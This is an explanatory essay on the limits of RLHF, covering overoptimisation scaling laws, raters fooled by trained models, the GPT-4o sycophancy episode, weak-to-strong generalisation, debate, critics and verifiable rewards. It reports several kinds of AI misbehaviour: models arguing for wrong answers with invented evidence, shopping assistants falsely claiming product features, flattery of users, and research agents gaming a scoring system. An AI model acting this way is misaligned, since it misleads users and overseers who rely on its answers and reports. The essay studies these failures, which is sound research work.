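For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, where quality is 1.36, and the gain is gone by d = 7.39. Reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

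Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that using larger reward models and training them on more comparisons reduced the damage from overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training but did not overoptimise more, although they tried only two sizes.

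Random noise in the scores would not by itself make quality fall. If a score equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, the share of any gain in score that is real is

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

When quality and the judge's errors have equal variances, half of the gain in score is real, so quality still rises with the score. This is why selecting answers with the noisy judge in the earlier example kept improving quality, even with 1,000 answers. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those in the comparisons used to train the reward model, where its rules of thumb stop working. Karpathy made a similar prediction about Go.

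### What later work has changed

The models in that study are tiny by current standards, and Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If answers' qualities are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

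K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The second term comes from counting the relevant answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, so even someone who extracted everything from the data could only pick the best of those. The best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ lies at most about σ · √(2 log N) above the mean.

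The limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer is relevant, it is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 and 5.4 for a million. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. K should grow in step with log(pM), since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

The theory treats each answer's quality as unrelated to every other's, which leaves out much of what a reward model does, but its prediction matched experiments in which a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced human raters. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the best achievable quality grew roughly with √(log M), though in some settings log M fitted about as well. The same pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. These experiments support the view that RLHF can tolerate careless raters, but they did not include errors that raters share,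 because the large model's scores defined true quality.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) summarises an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that select among finished answers. The analysis shows that as optimisation increases, quality can rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The pattern depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours. So a developer can't assume that a little optimisation is always safe.

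The problem persists in some newer methods that drop the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

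### Remedies for reward-model errors

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model. Under the formula above with α = 1 and β = 0.5, one long run to d = 4 gives a quality of 1.23. Four runs of length 1, each with a new reward model, give a total of 4. Gao and colleagues calculate that k rounds add βd · log k to the quality of a single run of the same total length d, if α and β stay the same from round to round and the distances add up.

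*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated raters. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the improvement tailed off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives. Restarting the policy from the original model each round was also safer than continuing from the latest policy, because policies that continued often failed to recover from early overoptimisation.

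The standard objective's penalty for drifting from the starting model helps less than might be expected. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting model, quality was no better with the penalty than without it, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. Developers still need fresh judgements to find where quality peaks.

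A third remedy is to train several reward models and optimise their average or lowest score, so that the policy gains little by exploiting the errors of just one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed this, but Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi describe its improvements as limited. Aouad and colleagues cite a later paper that concludes in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect this, since the reward models usually learn from the same comparisons and so have correlated errors.

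None of these remedies corrects rater errors. If raters find a wrong answer convincing, a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons will score it highly, and so will every member of an ensemble. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this kind of failure. They mention a robot hand in an early RLHF experiment that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### Raters who accept wrong answers

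Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes people more likely to approve wrong answers. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for judging correctly.

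For the passages, the researchers trained the model against two reward models, one trained on verdicts on this kind of question and the other on users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human verdicts, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests. Their raters worked similarly, writing an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| Task | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
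|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. Raters used the full three minutes on passages both before and after the training, and spent slightly longer on programs after it, so they had not become lazier. After RLHF, the models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read and often passed every test the raters wrote.

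Voting would make errors of this size worse. If all wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of five independent raters would accept 77% of them when each rater accepts 65.1%, compared with 33% at the earlier individual rate of 41.0%.

However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the passage experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found serious problems. The code had cut the passages so short during training that about 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model had not seen the passages at all. The policy therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have rewarded it for doing so. In the rerun, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

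When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model with the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They corrected only the experiment with the general reward model and did not repeat the human study. Roughly a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut short, a milder version of the same problem.

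In a reply published with another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues stand by their claim. They say that such cuts are common in practice, and that they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because real raters often lack the time to check long documents.

Chandna and colleagues make the stronger case about ordinary RLHF. When a policy can find the right answer and the reward model can check it, answering correctly is an easier way to earn reward than deceiving people. But the raters in the original study did accept more wrong answers. That experiment shows what RLHF can do when the training signal contains almost no information about the truth, but not how often this happens. It could also happen on tasks that are too hard for the raters.

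### Satisfied customers who bought the wrong product

A rater can also misjudge an answer because its consequences come later. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants that knew the features of three products, while customers could see at most the prices. The assistants were trained on feedback given at the end of the conversation, before the customer found out whether the product met their needs. During training, customers' satisfaction rose, but the real value of their purchases fell until they would have been better off buying nothing.

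*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested these assistants by varying what they knew about whether the cheapest product had a feature the customer wanted. When the product lacked the feature, the assistant claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Tests of the model's internal probabilities suggested that its claims depended less on the facts after RLHF, but that it had not become confused about them.

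The assistants also gave more answers that were literally true but misleading because of what they left out. Such answers harmed customers' choices more after RLHF than before. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted rose by only 8 to 10%, so the shopping results are probably close to a worst case.

Both papers call the training RLHF, but the feedback came from a language model with 70 billion parameters that played the customer. *RLHS* tested the result on 200 real people. They rated the assistant once after deciding whether to buy a product, and again after the buyers had learned whether it met their requirements.

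| Training feedback | First rating (out of 5) | Rating after the outcome | Buyers who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the outcome | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The second assistant was trained on ratings that the simulated customer gave after seeing a likely result of the purchase. The two assistants' first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who relied on them could not have told which assistant was misleading people. Asking for ratings later solved this problem, which collecting more of the early ratings would not have done. This works when somebody can observe or simulate the outcome, which is much easier for a television's resolution than for career advice.

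### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which researchers call sycophancy.

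One of the changes was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

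The pool of potential raters was far larger than any paid panel, but its size gave no protection because many users had the same preference. Even a mild preference can lead a model to flatter in most of its answers. Suppose flattery adds 0.5 points to an answer's reward, so that raters prefer the flattering version 62% of the time, and the starting model flatters in 5% of its answers. The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.5/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 148, and the policy flatters in 89% of its answers. With β = 0.5, flattery rises to only 13%, but the stronger penalty for departing from the starting model also limits real improvements.

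OpenAI's checks before the release mostly measured the same thing, whether users liked the model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers noticed something that the users' ratings did not show. They said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify this as sycophancy, and OpenAI had no specific test for it. OpenAI trusted the user data and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

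OpenAI has since added such a test and said it would block releases over behavioural problems even when the user data looks good. These changes are sensible, but its account includes no measurements of how much each cause contributed or how well the new checks work.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier studies in which some kinds of sycophancy increased after RLHF, possibly because raters favoured agreement. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can solve the problem, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether the rater's pick was better or just more agreeable. That is right about adding more comparisons of the same kind, but too strong if it means all human feedback. A rater who knows the correct answer, or who isn't the person being flattered, has less reason to reward agreement.

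### Warning signs

No single measurement shows that a model is exploiting its judges. The following signs are useful mainly in combination.

- The reward model's score rises, but new raters don't prefer the newer answers. This points to reward-model errors, and fresh comparisons should help.
- Approval rises while an independent measure stays flat or falls, as in the study by Wen and colleagues. This points to rater errors.
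- Raters accept a growing share of the answers that are known to be wrong. This can reveal a problem even while overall accuracy is improving.
- The model's lead shrinks when raters have more time, more expertise or knowledge of the outcome. The passages that Wen and colleagues used would take most people about a quarter of an hour to read, but the raters had three minutes. Nobody in that study tested whether longer would have been enough, and the labellers who searched for planted flaws in summaries without a time limit still missed most of them.
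- Answers become longer, more confident or more technical without becoming more accurate.
- The policy gives nearly the same answer whatever the question, like the one that almost always chose the same letter.
- Experienced testers are uneasy about a model that ordinary users like.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model that showed several signs at once after being trained on legal questions with an automatic reward instead of human raters. Of 320 test questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how confident and lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to the maximum.

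The decline also started early. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward improved from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%. A developer who tested only the finished model would have found the problem more than 400 steps later.

Longer answers are only weak evidence that a model is exploiting its judges, because they can also contain more useful information. Comparing answers of similar length helps to separate these explanations. The model that wrote the Reddit summaries kept most of its lead when compared this way. To test whether raters reward confidence, a developer can have them judge two versions of the same answer that differ only in tone. If the confident version wins just as often when the answer is wrong, raters are rewarding the tone.

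Most of these checks need a set of questions with known answers, which the developer keeps out of training. The set doesn't have to be large to detect an effect as big as the one in the passage experiment. With 200 wrong answers from each version of the model, and one verdict on each, the standard error of the difference in acceptance rates is about 5 percentage points, while the observed rise was 24. Reliably detecting a rise of 5 points would take well over 1,000 wrong answers from each version.

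## Whether human judgement sets a provable limit, and what can raise it

Pooling more raters' judgements does not remove a mistake that most raters share, and a model trained on those judgements will usually learn it. Some researchers go further and hold that human judgement puts a hard limit on what such training can achieve.

### Judging before or after the consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call prejudgement, in which an expert rates an agent's action before its consequences are known. They write that such rewards usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the agent cannot discover strategies that the rater undervalues. An AI health adviser trained this way learns to give the advice doctors approve of, whether or not patients get better.

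They would replace such ratings with grounded rewards, which measure what happens after the action. The health adviser could earn reward when a user's resting heart rate falls, and a language tutor when the pupil does well in an exam. People can supply grounded rewards too. An expert who approves a cake recipe after reading it is predicting how the cake will turn out, while someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence. So the ceiling depends on whether people judge an action before or after seeing its consequences, not just on whether the reward comes from people.

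Silver and Sutton support the claim with examples but don't prove it. Their claim includes the word "usually", which allows for raters who recognise a good strategy when they see it and so don't hold the agent back. In their most persuasive example, experts of 1,000 years ago might have rewarded a theistic explanation of a physical problem, and those of 300 years ago a Newtonian one. A larger panel would have made the same error, and it took experiments to expose it.

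Grounded rewards can take many users and weeks to collect, which is one reason developers still rely on prejudgement. Suppose one bedtime routine improves sleep by 0.3 standard deviations more than another, but doctors prefer the worse one. Detecting the difference by the usual statistical standards takes about 175 users on each routine and weeks of waiting, while a doctor can give an opinion in a minute.

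Rewarding a consequence can also train the wrong behaviour. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes likes and profit. The thumbs-up ratings in ChatGPT were also a real consequence, since users were reacting to answers they had received, yet they helped train GPT-4o to flatter. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' overall satisfaction could adjust which signals count. That should help, but the result would again depend on people's opinions.

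### An attempt at a proof

Rodriguez Dominguez (2026), in *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck*, tries to prove that human judgement limits how well a model can perform. A model's average error can be measured against the truth or against people's judgements, and training can reduce only the second. According to Theorem 1, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the model's error against the truth stays above the lowest achievable error by at least some positive amount γ.

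The proof is short because its assumptions already contain the result. Assumption 2 is that training finds a model that fits the judgements as well as possible. Assumption 3 is that every such model has a true error at least γ above the minimum. The theorem follows immediately, but only because Assumption 3 already includes the claim in question, that people's judgements lead away from the truth. The proof doesn't use the assumption behind the paper's title, that all information about the truth passes through people. Rodriguez Dominguez also derives the limit in other branches of mathematics, but at least two of those versions also assume a nonzero bias or gap.

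The paper divides the supposed floor into random noise, distorted preferences, and detail that people lose when they express a judgement. Independent noise with a mean of zero doesn't belong on this list, because it averages out as judgements accumulate and the theorem concerns unlimited data.

Theorem 7, which deals with RLHF directly, assumes that people value each policy at its true worth plus a bias. It states that unless the bias is the same for every policy, the one people like best must be worse than the best available. This is false, because a bias does harm only when it changes which option people rank first. If two answers have true values of 1 and 0, and people's biases towards them are 0.5 and 0, people value them at 1.5 and 0 and still choose the better one. If the biases were 0 and 1.5, people would value the answers at 1 and 1.5 and choose the worse one.

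A more interesting version relies on the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory:

I(truth; model) ≤ I(truth; judgements)

The mutual information I(A; B) measures, in bits, how much information B gives about A. If a model learns only from people's judgements, no way of processing those judgements can extract more information about the truth than they contain.

The paper then derives a minimum error by comparing the information in a judgement with the information needed to answer a question. But the finished model also receives the question, and information accumulates across judgements. A label that is right 70% of the time gives only about 0.12 bits of information about which of two equally likely answers is better. As in the earlier example of medical doses, though, 1,000 such labels can establish a rule almost for certain, and the model can then apply it to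 patients no rater has considered.

One part of the paper's argument is correct. If raters would give the same verdicts whichever of two claims were true, nobody can tell from the verdicts which one is. Suppose no doctor knows whether two drugs are dangerous together, and there is a 50% chance that they are. A model trained only on doctors' verdicts will have a 50% chance of being wrong about them, however large the model is.

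That limit need not be what a panel can judge. Rodriguez Dominguez counts curated text as human supervision, along with labels and rankings, so the limit applies to everything people have written down. A table of trial results might show the dangerous combination before any doctor has noticed it.

The experiments add little support. Reward models had to pick which of two chatbot answers people had preferred. They were right 40% to 44% of the time with human labels alone, and 44% to 47% with an added signal from a language model. Random guessing would score 50%. Unless many of the pairs were ties, reversing every choice would raise 40% to 60%, so the results suggest a fault in the data, training or scoring. Rodriguez Dominguez reports that the combined signal matched or beat human labels at every size of training set, but with 8,000 pairs all three models did slightly better with human labels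 alone.

An artificial test with a known reward gave accuracies of 49% to 51%, again close to guessing. In a test on school mathematics, the combined signal reached 100%, but the added signal there was whether the answer was correct.

### Learning more than the labels contain

A model can surpass its raters without any extra information in their verdicts if it already has the knowledge from pretraining. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with small models in place of people. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure was the share of the gap that the larger model, the student, recovered:

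share = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90%, and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every case. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the share was about 25%. Changing the loss to favour confident answers, even ones that contradicted the labels, raised it to nearly 80%. But on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%.

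Leike, who worked on the study, called this some evidence that RLHF will not scale. In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, he reasoned that once models are smarter than people, people will be weak supervisors and will fail to bring out much of what the models can do. He also acknowledged that people differ from small models, which makes this an argument by analogy.

Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits its supervisor's labels would copy the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during its first pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on the ChatGPT task, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Extra labels from the same raters can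 therefore make a reward model worse by teaching it mistakes it had avoided.

The analogy may make human raters look like better supervisors than they are. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did, perhaps because a small model's mistakes are hard to imitate. Human misconceptions could be easier to imitate, since language models are trained on text that contains many of them. The large models had also been trained on text by people who could do these tasks, whereas nobody has written examples of superhuman work. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a mathematical treatment, likewise assumes that the stronger model already has relevant knowledge from pretraining.

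Later experiments have closed far more of the gap. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from a weak teacher's internal activity, whether the teacher's answer was correct. They then trained the student on only the answers that the network rated most likely to be correct. The table gives the accuracy of two pairs of models from Qwen3, Alibaba's open model family.

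| Teacher, student and test | Teacher | Student before | Unfiltered labels | Trusted labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters, 14 billion, general knowledge | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 8 billion, competition mathematics | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |

Even unfiltered labels from a much weaker teacher produced most of the gain, so the training probably drew out abilities the students already had. The filter had learned from correct answers to similar questions, and it worked poorly on a different kind of task. A developer would therefore need trustworthy labels for a similar task.

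Reward models remain the difficult case. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained large reward models (the students) on labels from small ones (the teachers), then tested the students on preferences from other datasets. One student trained on a dataset of harmless and harmful answers beat its teacher by 1.5 points on that dataset but by only 0.5 on another. Penalising students for drifting from their pretrained state usually helped, but one student trained this way still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on a new dataset. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that plain training on weak labels often left the student worse than its supervisors when the data changed.

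The highest figure for chat preferences comes from AI agents that did the research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

However, the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the correct labels guided their search. Some agents also exploited the scoring system, for example by changing one prediction at a time to find the right answer. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

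If a policy surpasses its panel of raters in this way while their judgements remain the only reward, it is still a product of RLHF, and it refutes the argument that training cannot go beyond the panel. A filter or search that relies on correct answers uses information from outside the panel, so its success doesn't count against the argument.

### Giving judges better tools

Another approach is to help raters notice what they would have missed. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 to criticise computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written, then ranked several criticisms of each program, and the critic learned from these rankings through RLHF. Because the contractors had inserted the bugs themselves, they had a known fault to check the criticisms against.

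The critic, CriticGPT, caught many more of the hidden bugs than contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent 50 minutes on a review. For naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the critic's comments to a person's 63% of the time. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic reported fewer nonexistent problems than the critic alone, and wrote more thorough reviews than people working without it.

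McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the answer alongside the criticism, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without criticisms, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. If it flagged half of all the answers, the confirmed cases would be 12% of the total, twice the unaided rate, but if it flagged a quarter, they would be 6%, the same as the unaided rate.

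Nobody in the study trained a new chatbot on the assisted ratings, so the effect on the final model is unknown. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases. This matters particularly for a panel, because raters who all read the same critic's comments are likely to make the same mistakes.

A model can also learn to write answers that are easier to check. In his talk, Leike described an OpenAI experiment with school mathematics problems in which one model tried to convince a small verifier of correct solutions and another tried to convince it of wrong ones. As training went on, people given 45 seconds to judge a solution became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained a model only to be correct, people's accuracy fell. However, the model trained to write clearer solutions solved considerably fewer problems than it could have.

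In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In theory, debate lets a simple judge settle questions even beyond NP, but the evidence from people is more modest. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 participants on questions about little-known science and technology. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another argued for a false one.

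Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Accuracy didn't improve when a single model argued for one answer, which might be the false one. Votes weighted across several judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. The starting figures are low partly because the researchers had about half the judges begin with a false belief about the topic.

Even 57.6% accuracy in choosing between two statements can matter, because crossing 50% can change which answer a reward model learns to prefer. Most judges may still be wrong on some questions despite that average.

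An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate made people 6.9 points more accurate at judging COVID-19 claims, while advice from a single model made them 1.3 points less accurate.

Results with AI judges are mixed. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop might be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming and logic problems and defend its answers, while a critic could agree or object. A weaker model then judged each answer.

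In three of the five model pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong answers it would otherwise have accepted. This is useful in training because accepting a wrong answer reinforces a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

The critic made no difference in the other two pairings. In those, it was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it is easy to test in advance whether a critic judges answers more accurately than the judge does. One criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

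These experiments used finished models and didn't train new ones on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues summarise two studies from 2026 that did train with debate. In one, reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. In the other, debate reduced exploitation compared with ordinary training on an AI model's feedback.

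Training with critics or debates is still RLHF as long as people give the verdicts, but the limit rises to what an assisted panel can recognise. The argument's benchmark is unaided expert judges, so a model that surpasses them may simply have learned from judges who had help. When an AI model gives the verdicts, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the training is no longer RLHF in the argument's sense.

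### Rewards from a checker

A verifiable reward replaces the human verdict altogether. A proof checker, for example, goes through a formal proof line by line and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. A confident tone doesn't affect the result, and a valid proof is accepted even if no mathematician would have thought of it or could easily follow it. A sound checker rewards only valid proofs, however rarely they appear.

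AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, shows how far working with a proof checker can take a model beyond its human examples. Silver and Sutton report that it started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by working with the checker. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

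AI systems have since moved from competition problems to open ones. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs also exist in a form that the proof checker Lean can read. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months.

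No panel could have supplied these proofs, because nobody had them, so we can call them superhuman without polling experts, at least on these problems. We can't tell from the proofs how much of the ability came from verifiable rewards, since a checker accepts any valid proof, regardless of how its author learned to write it. OpenAI, for instance, didn't disclose in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra how much each kind of training contributed.

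People still decide what to check. Someone has to state the theorem formally, and a correct proof of a misstated theorem is useless. Software tests are weaker than proof checkers because they cover only the cases their writers thought of, and a policy can learn to pass them with a faulty program. But training on rewards from proof checkers or tests is not RLHF, because nobody's opinion of the answer affects the reward. Its successes therefore show that a model can exceed the ceiling when developers stop relying on the panel, but they don't refute the argument about panels.

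### Tasks without a checker

Researchers disagree about whether this progress will carry over to work that no program can check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but when they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

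Silver and Sutton are more optimistic, because they think many measurable consequences in the world could serve as rewards. Epoch's tests of models on its own office work partly support each view, since every model fell short of the employee standard but the best scores rose quickly. Models could therefore improve quickly on both kinds of task even if a gap between the two remains.

The dispute is hard to settle because people also grade the open-ended work. A reviewer, like a rater, might reject a good paper because it is unfamiliar. But some of the faults Epoch found, such as presenting failed runs as a finding, had little to do with taste.

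Developers are trying to extend reinforcement learning to such work with rubrics. Experts write a list of criteria, and an AI model checks each answer against it and turns the result into a reward. *HealthBench* uses this kind of grading to test models. A rubric helps catch omissions, which raters often overlook. If the list includes a warning about a drug interaction, the grader doesn't need to think of the warning to notice that an answer lacks it. A rubric can also combine points that different experts thought of, which a vote between two finished answers can't do.

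But a rubric contains only what its writers can put into words, so it loses the tacit knowledge that makes comparisons useful. The reader in the poetry example had a mistaken theory of what she liked. A model trained on her choices between poems could write one of quality 6. If she wrote a rubric from her theory, the model would earn the most reward for a poem of quality 2, the quality of her own poems. For tasks like this, a rubric could set a lower ceiling than RLHF does.

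The AI grading model adds its own mistakes, such as approving flawed reasoning that ends in the right answer. Elasky and colleagues observe that attempts to fix AI-generated rewards often bring back human experts to design rubrics and select data.

Imperfect rewards can still work under some conditions. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested reinforcement learning with few examples, with noisy rewards, and with rewards that the model generated itself. Training succeeded when reward and performance on new problems rose together for a long time. It failed when reward quickly reached its maximum, a sign that the model was memorising. Models whose written reasoning supported their answers before this training were more likely to succeed. A small Llama model that had failed in all three settings succeeded after further pretraining and practice on worked examples.

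Training on a rubric still relies partly on human judgement, because people choose the criteria and their weights. But if nobody compares the answers, it is no longer RLHF in the argument's sense. The limit is then set by what experts can specify in advance and a model can check. That limit may be higher or lower than one set by what the same experts would recognise in a finished answer.
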